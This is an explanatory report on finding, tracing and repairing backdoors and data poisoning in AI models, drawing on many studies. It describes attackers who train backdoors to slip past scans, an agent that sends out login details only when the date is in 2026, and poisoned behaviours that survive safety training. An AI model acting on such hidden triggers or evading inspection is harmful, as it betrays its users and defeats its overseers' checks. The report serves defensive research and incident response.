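False alarms matter most when backdoors are rare. Suppose 10 of the 10,000 models on a public website have one. A scanner that finds 88% of backdoors and wrongly flags 1% of clean models would flag about 9 backdoored models and 100 clean ones. Someone would have to investigate all 109, without always knowing what counts as a fault. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that a model given the prompt "Respond Spanish:" will answer in Spanish, which is technically much like a backdoor. It argues that a defender who doesn't know the attacker's aim will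 find many such harmless behaviours. The Microsoft results suggest this problem is manageable for fixed sentences, but it is more serious for a ranking of unusual subjects, because some subjects will always rank highest.

### Attackers who know the test

Some attackers will train their backdoor to pass a particular scan. Khilar tried this by penalising the poisoned model during training for the pattern that the scan detects. The scan then missed the trigger in every case, while the backdoor still worked perfectly. Haselhorst and colleagues tried something similar against their own method, but the attempt reduced the backdoor's success from 100% to between 13% and 48%. This is encouraging, although they tried it on only the Harry Potter backdoor. Both attacks require control over how the model is trained, so someone who can only add pages to the web or examples to a dataset could not use them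 directly.

Khilar cites proofs that someone who constructs a network's parameters can hide a backdoor so well that no practical inspection will find it. These proofs do not cover an attacker who only poisons data and leaves the parameters to ordinary training. There is also a theoretical argument that if a model can learn a backdoor from examples, an inspector can recover it from the model's parameters. For now, scale is a more immediate limit on inspection. As Khilar reports, the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, concluded that weight analysis "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures".

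Scanners developed on fine-tuned backdoors may also fail to find those planted in pre-training. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) studied models whose developers had planted harmless triggers in the pre-training text. It suggests that such backdoors may use the model's normal circuits, so a search for abnormal activity could miss them. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examined an 8-billion-parameter model from the same family, which switched from English to French after a Latin phrase. Programs that read the model's internal activity still classified the text as English through many of the later layers.

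A detector that scores well on standard benchmarks may therefore not do as well on models from elsewhere. For this reason, Yan, Mo and colleagues varied how they planted backdoors in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024). The trigger may also take a form the scanner does not search for. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites attacks whose triggers consist of several short strings scattered through a conversation, and one triggered by fine-tuning the model.

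### Watching the model in use

A monitor may detect a backdoor when somebody uses it, even if testing never presented the trigger. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which MacDiarmid and colleagues used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Given one triggered input and one ordinary input, the probe scored the triggered one higher more than 99% of the time, even though its training examples contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) also separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, but its researchers already knew the trigger.

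A customer who uses a chatbot through a provider's service cannot read its internal activity but can check what it tries to do. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an agent that sent out login details only when the system date was in 2026. Testers who ran it with a 2025 date would have seen nothing wrong, so it makes sense to vary the date, language and user's role. A separate program that inspects each command could block the transfer even if nobody had identified the trigger. Such programs are not always reliable, and *SilentCall* cites an attack that two existing ones failed to stop. They also do little to stop harmful answers, such as false medical advice.

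### Release tests for a driving system

A car's developer can use scenario tests to check for triggers that no search over pixels would find, because these tests can include whole objects and events. The developer builds a situation in a simulator or on a closed track and changes one thing at a time. If a muddy patch beside the road makes the planned path shift sideways, the tester can tell that something is wrong without knowing why. Testing every combination of 20 objects, 10 positions, 5 kinds of weather and 4 speeds takes 4,000 runs.

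These tests can expose backdoors that respond to the listed objects, and sometimes to similar ones. The backdoor that Shuai and colleagues planted also responded to some riders in blue, so a hundred clips of riders in various colours might well have revealed it. But an attacker can train the model to ignore close matches to the trigger, as Chen and colleagues did with their two-car manoeuvre. Scenario lists should therefore include combinations of road users as well as single objects. A simulator is best for finding errors that build up as the car moves, but it may draw an object too crudely to set off a backdoor that the real object would set off.

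Another test is to compare two models trained on data from different suppliers. They should mostly agree on the same recordings, so an unusual group of disagreements may point to poisoning. The test works especially well on the training data, because most backdoor attacks leave examples of the trigger there. A model trained without the suspect supplier's images would probably read most of the 200 stickered signs as stop signs and so disagree with their labels. Hidden-trigger attacks are an exception because their poisoned pictures do not show the trigger.

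Comparing two models can miss planted behaviour if they share a poisoned dataset, pre-trained component or "teacher" model, because both may make the same mistake. Differences unrelated to poisoning also create a lot of work. If the models differ on 1% of a million pictures, someone has to sort through 10,000 cases, preferably grouped by supplier and type of object.

Developers can also run a new model in shadow mode, where it receives a car's sensor data and plans a path while a person or the existing software drives. The developer then looks for places where the planned path differs from the one the car took. Suppose the cars meet a yellow delivery rider once every 5,000 km. In a million kilometres they would meet 200, and a model that failed 86% of the time would plan to keep going towards about 170 of them. The test can therefore reveal a trigger that is common in traffic, as well as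 general faults and mistakes in unfamiliar places, but not a sticker that the attacker has yet to put up. Because the new model never steers, the test also doesn't show how it would recover from its own mistakes.

In a staged release, the model first controls a few cars, perhaps at low speed or with a safety driver, and the developer adds more cars and roads if nothing goes wrong. This can expose faults that appear only when the model steers, such as a small lane error that keeps growing. If the cars cover a million kilometres without a given kind of failure, the developer can be 95% confident that such failures happen fewer than about three times per million kilometres on similar roads and in similar conditions. An attacker can wait until the release is complete before presenting a backdoor's trigger. If someone presents it earlier, fewer cars carry the model, which is the main protection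 a staged release offers against a backdoor.

### What a buyer can establish

A buyer's access determines which of these tests they can run. The table assumes that every buyer can run the model and see its outputs, and that a buyer with the training data can also train a comparison model on part of it. A model that passes a test is less likely to have some faults, but none of these tests can prove that it has no backdoor.

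| Test | With the training data | With the model's parameters | With outputs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on separate data | How often the model fails on ordinary inputs, and whether the test data shares a source with the training data | How often it fails on ordinary inputs | How often it fails on ordinary inputs |
| Trigger reconstruction for images | Whether a suspected patch appears in the training pictures | Whether a small fixed patch controls one class | Very little, because the search normally needs the parameters |
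| Scan for trigger phrases | Whether a suspected phrase appears in the data, and with what answers | Whether the model reveals a phrase that changes its behaviour | Whether phrases the buyer thinks of change the answers |
| Inspection of internal activity or parameters | Little without the parameters, though the buyer can train a clean model for comparison | Which subjects or tokens the model handles unusually | Nothing |
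| Scenario tests | Whether rare cues found in the data change the model's behaviour | Whether cues on the buyer's list change it | Whether cues on the buyer's list change it |
| Comparison of independently trained models | Which supplier's examples account for a disagreement | Where the models disagree, if a second one is available | Where the models disagree, if a second one is available |
| Running without control, then staged release | Which faults appear in normal use, and which training examples resemble them | Which faults appear in normal use | Which faults appear in normal use, if the supplier allows such a trial |
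| Checks on each action | Whether an action breaks a rule, whatever caused it | The same, with a possible warning from internal activity | Whether an action breaks a rule, if the buyer can see it before it takes effect |

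## Tracing and removing the effects of corrupted data

When a test, a crash or a customer's complaint suggests that somebody has poisoned a model, the developer has to prevent further harm and find out what happened. These aims can conflict, because deleting the suspect data or overwriting the model may destroy the evidence.

### The order of work

1. **Limit or withdraw the model.** Microsoft took Tay offline completely, but a smaller step may be enough. A chatbot can give a fixed reply on the affected subject, and a car company can return its fleet to earlier software. The developer should also pause automatic training, or the next update may learn from more poisoned examples.
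2. **Preserve the data and logs.** This means copying the model, its training data and settings, the dated records and hashes, and the exact input that led to the failure. Any program that deletes old data on a schedule has to stop.
3. **Reproduce the behaviour.** The developer runs a copy of the model on the same input many times, with web search and stored memories turned off to rule them out as the cause. Changing the input a little at a time helps to show what sets the behaviour off.
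4. **Find the responsible examples.**
5. **Repair the model.**
6. **Retest it.** The tests should include the original input, variations on it and the usual release tests, since a repair might remove the response to one trigger but not to a similar one.
7. **Close the entry point.** This can wait until now only because the first step stopped new data from reaching the model. It has to happen before training resumes.

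### Tracing a failure to its examples

If a chatbot repeats a false claim, the developer can search the training data for that claim. When an autonomous vehicle misreads a road sign, the developer has no equivalent text to search for, and any of several million pictures might have contributed to the mistake.

Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, start from a single failure, in which the model $F$ gave the input $x_a$ the wrong label $y_a$. Their program estimates how each training example affected the model's final layer, and uses these estimates to sort the examples into two clusters. It then fine-tunes a copy of the model to forget one cluster, and runs the failing input through this copy, $F^-$. The program treats the forgotten cluster as innocent if

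$$\ell(F(x_a), y_a) \ge \ell(F^-(x_a), y_a)$$

The program treats a cluster of examples as harmless if the model is at least as confident in the wrong label without the cluster as with it. It discards that cluster, divides the remaining examples in two and repeats the process until it can discard no more. The examples left over are suspected of being corrupted.

In a test with a BadNets backdoor, the loss for the wrong label averaged 0.09, which corresponds to a probability of about 91%. Forgetting a clean cluster reduced the loss to 0.02 (a probability of about 98%), while forgetting a poisoned cluster raised it to 6.91 (about 0.1%). The difference is clear because the program evaluates whole groups of examples.

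Shan and colleagues tested the program on nine combinations of attack and dataset. At least 98.4% of the examples it flagged were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8% of the poisoned examples. Searching ImageNet's 1.28 million pictures took about 2.5 to 3.5 hours on one graphics processor. In an attack that used a pair of real eyeglasses as the trigger, the program found 97.1% of the poisoned pictures, and almost everything it flagged was poisoned. The spectral signatures method found 67.4%, and more than half of what it flagged was clean. An investigator who starts from a known failure therefore has a large advantage over someone screening data before anything has gone wrong.

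The program can also help distinguish poisoning from evasion. If forgetting either cluster disrupts the failure, it rules out poisoning as the cause. In tests, it did not misclassify any of 2,000 evasion attacks or 500 ordinary mistakes as poisoning.

These tests used image and malware classifiers, and in the attacks with false labels the researchers poisoned a large share of the data, 10%. The method also needs the full training set and the exact input that caused the failure. If a car logs only "no rider detected", the developer also needs the camera recording. Shan and colleagues warn that an attacker might design a failure that the program would wrongly trace to an innocent supplier. They recommend that a person check the result against provenance records before accusing anyone.

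In federated learning, the training data stays on the devices, so an investigator has to look for malicious devices rather than corrupted data. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) extends poison tracing to this case.

### Influence estimates and language models

Another approach scores the examples one at a time. An influence function estimates how a failure would change if one training example had counted for slightly less, without retraining the model. Let $g_z$ be the gradient for a training example $z$, which describes how training on $z$ would push each parameter, and let $g_a$ be the gradient for the failure. The score is

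$$I(z) = g_a^{\top} H^{-1} g_z$$

where $H$ describes how the training loss curves around the finished model. Leaving $H$ aside, an example scores highly if it pushes the parameters in the direction that makes the bad output more likely.

This worked poorly on the BadNets attack, with precision and recall below 69% on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, the calculation had not finished after 15 days on four graphics processors.

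Researchers have greatly reduced the computing resources this calculation needs for language models. *LoRIF* (2026) compresses the gradients enough to score training data for a model with 70 billion parameters. EK-FAC, an existing method, is more accurate but orders of magnitude slower. Researchers usually check such scores by retraining the model on many subsets of the data. This takes too much computation even at 7 billion parameters, so the evidence for large models is less direct.

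In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) dropped $H$ and computed gradients for only the last four blocks of the network. They processed all 939,343 examples of a fine-tuning dataset in about an hour on eight H100 processors. At that speed, a billion documents of similar length would take about 44 days, or less than half a day with a hundred times the hardware.

Accuracy is a bigger obstacle than speed. Reddy and colleagues tested whether their scores could trace models' broad misbehaviour to the insecure code they were trained on. When they compared a randomly chosen insecure example with a secure one, the insecure example scored higher 86.5% of the time for a Mistral model but only 60.4% for a Qwen model. Guessing would give 50%. If 250 poisoned documents were hidden among a billion, a method that ranked them above 99.9% of the clean documents would still rank a million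 clean ones above them.

Scores of this quality are still useful for filtering data as a precaution. Reddy and colleagues removed the 20% of fine-tuning examples whose effect on the model was most like that of unsafe answers. Models trained on the rest were harder to trick into giving unsafe answers, with one attack's success rate falling by up to 22%. Nobody had planted the removed examples, and many looked harmless, such as arithmetic problems told as stories. A developer could reasonably discard nearly 190,000 such examples, but could not treat each one as evidence of sabotage.

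Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, got much better results on planted backdoors with a method called RepT. It records a model's internal state just before the model answers, and how that state would have to change to produce the answer, then looks for training examples with a similar record. The team tested RepT on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, each fine-tuned on a mixture of clean and poisoned examples. At least 99.7% of the 250 examples RepT ranked highest were poisoned, compared with less than 8% for every gradient-based method they tried. RepT can also highlight the words in an example that contributed most to the bad answer.

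These tests used small fine-tuning sets, so they do not show that RepT could search a pre-training collection. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) describes CodeTracer, a gradient-free tool for models that write code. It searches for fine-tuning examples that share the structure and meaning of a malicious piece of code. All these methods start from an observed failure, so they can't find the examples behind a backdoor that nobody has triggered.

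### Restoring, retraining and pruning

Restoring an earlier model is the quickest repair, and it works if the developer has a copy saved before the model was trained on the first poisoned example. But the developer loses everything the model has learned since then, which in a car may include fixes for other dangerous faults.

Retraining without the bad data keeps the later improvements. If the poison was in 2,000 fine-tuning conversations, the developer can return to the pre-trained model and repeat only the fine-tuning. If it was in the pre-training text, the developer has to repeat pre-training, at least from the last copy saved before the model was trained on the first poisoned document. Identifying that copy requires a record of the order in which the training data was used.

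Retraining can fail if the developer misses some of the poison. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, researchers manipulated 1% of the training data, and retraining did not remove the effects even when they knew 80% of the manipulated examples. Schoepf and Foster (2024) likewise point out in *Potion* that the new model can learn the same trigger from the remaining examples.

The frequency formula suggests why removing most of the corrupted data may not be enough. Suppose the developer with 200 mislabelled pictures of stickered stop signs finds and removes 160 of them. The other 40 still outnumber the 12 clean pictures, so the formula gives the wrong label a probability of 77%. The developer would have to remove at least 189 to bring that probability below half. If all 200 came from one supplier, it would be safer to discard everything from that supplier, including the clean pictures.

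Pruning removes the parts of a network that seem to carry the backdoor. Fine-Pruning, for example, removes units that ordinary inputs do not activate, on the assumption that only the trigger uses them. It needs little more than the model and some clean data. But a backdoor may use the same circuits as ordinary behaviour, as the studies of triggers planted in pre-training suggested.

A gentler method, selective synaptic dampening (SSD), weakens parameters that matter much more to the known poisoned examples than to the rest of the data. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, SSD removed a BadNets backdoor with only 10% of the poisoned examples identified. But SSD can damage ordinary performance. Schoepf and Foster measured an average accuracy loss of 5.68% with SSD, which their own version reduced to 1.41%.

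### Tests of unlearning

SSD is one of many approximate unlearning methods, which are meant to make a model behave as if it had never been trained on certain examples, using much less computation than retraining. Researchers developed many of them to meet requests to delete personal data.

Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight unlearning methods, including SSD and plain further training on clean data. They gave each method favourable conditions, with a complete list of the poisoned examples and up to 10% of the computing used in the original training. They tested the methods on GPT-2, a small language model, fine-tuned on film reviews, and on an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. No method removed every kind of poison or consistently matched retraining.

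Further training on clean data worked well against availability poisoning. When 2.5% of the training pictures were poisoned, it raised the image classifier's accuracy from 69.6% to 86.7%, compared with 89.2% for retraining. But further training usually failed to remove targeted poisoning, even though accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed high. Gradient ascent, which reverses the training steps for the poisoned examples, helped against targeted poisoning in the image classifier but not in GPT-2. It reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance when used against availability poisoning.

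Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons for these failures. Poisoned examples move the model's parameters further than the same number of clean ones, and in directions that training on clean examples hardly affects. Their evidence comes from much simpler models. If the second explanation is right, a developer who knows the trigger might do better with clean examples that contain it, such as correctly labelled images of stop signs with stickers, than with more ordinary data.

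SSD's success against BadNets is consistent with these results, because the image test used subtle changes to pictures instead of a visible patch like the one in BadNets. *MUBox* (2025), a later comparison of unlearning methods, also found that success varied greatly with the type and setting of the attack. Against false labels, a method related to pruning, which pushes many parameters towards zero, best balanced removing the poison with keeping the model useful.

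### Poison that survives later training

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a chatbot's later training removes poison that came from web text. The researchers poisoned 0.1% of the pre-training text for models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters, then put the models through clean fine-tuning and preference training.

Three of the four planted behaviours survived. Two of them needed a trigger, which made the models write gibberish in up to 100% of answers or repeat confidential text they had been given. The third, making false comparisons, needed no trigger, and the largest model still claimed after all its training that California is bigger than Texas. The gibberish backdoor survived even when the researchers reduced the poisoned share to 0.001%, but they did not test the other behaviours at such low shares.

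The fourth backdoor was meant to make the models comply with harmful requests, but it had no measurable effect on safety after the later training. This is possibly because safety training directly opposes such compliance, whereas it does not correct false claims about the size of California. The models may also have been too weak to learn the behaviour properly, since they often wrote incoherent text when given the trigger. In other experiments, some backdoors have survived safety training.

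The agents that Hu and colleagues trained also kept a backdoor through every later stage. Developers therefore can't assume that later training will remove planted behaviour unless the training addresses that behaviour.

| Repair | Cost | What the developer must have kept | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restoring an earlier model | Little computing, but the loss of everything learned since | A saved model from before the first poisoned example, and a way to date that example | Removes all later poison, if the date is right |
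| Retraining without the bad data | A repeat of the affected stage and every later one | The training data, the settings and a model from before that stage | The best repair if the developer finds nearly all the poison, but it failed with 80% found in *Corrective Machine Unlearning* |
| Further training on clean data | Up to a tenth of the original computing in the tests | The current model and trusted data | Restored most lost accuracy but usually left targeted poison, according to Pawelczyk and colleagues |
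| Pruning or dampening | Little computing, and some accuracy | The current model, clean data and, for SSD, some of the poisoned examples | SSD removed one BadNets backdoor but not every kind of poison |
| Other approximate unlearning | Up to a tenth of the original computing in the tests | The current model and the poisoned examples, usually with clean data | Depends on the attack and the model, according to *MUBox* |

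### A false claim learned three updates ago

Suppose a parcel company fine-tunes its chatbot every week on recent conversations and is now using version 40. Customers have 60 days to claim for a lost parcel, but one complains that the chatbot told her she had seven.

The company pauses the weekly training, gives the chatbot a fixed reply about deadlines and copies all the data. It then asks each of the last five versions about the deadline 100 times, with web search and memory turned off. Versions 36 and 37 never give the false deadline. Version 38 gives it 30 times, version 39 gives it 45 times and version 40 gives it 60 times. The false deadline therefore probably entered with update 38, so the company puts version 37 back into service the same day.

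In the dated data for update 38, the company finds 80 conversations that mention a seven-day deadline, all from 16 accounts opened that month. The problem kept growing because the company then trained on the chatbot's own answers, including 300 conversations in the data for the next two updates in which it gave honest customers the false deadline. If the company removed only the conversations from the 16 accounts, the chatbot would learn the claim again from these 300.

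The company removes both groups and reads everything else the 16 accounts wrote. It then repeats the three updates, starting from version 37. It asks the new version about the deadline 300 times in varied wording and gets no false answers, so it can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of answers to such questions are false. Before restarting the weekly training, it excludes new accounts and any answer about company rules that lacks an employee's approval. Version 37 passed a test for only one claim, so the company also checks it for other faults.

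If the company had saved the models but not the date-stamped data, it could still have identified update 38 and restored version 37. But it could not have traced the accounts or repeated the updates, so it would have lost three weeks of learning, and the same people could have tried again.

If the company had kept the dated data but no saved versions of its chatbot, it could have found when the claim first appeared and who wrote it. But it would have had to restart from the original pre-trained model and repeat 40 updates instead of three. The new chatbot might also have differed from the old one in ways that needed testing.

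With neither, the company would have had only version 40 and perhaps some undated conversations. It could have searched the conversations for the seven-day claim, removed the matches and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the pre-trained model on the rest. If the conversations were gone too, it could have trained version 40 on correct answers about deadlines, or kept the fixed reply permanently. Either would probably have dealt with this claim, because the company knows the true deadline. But it could not have found out who planted the claim or what else they had planted, and any false claims customers had not noticed would have stayed in the model.
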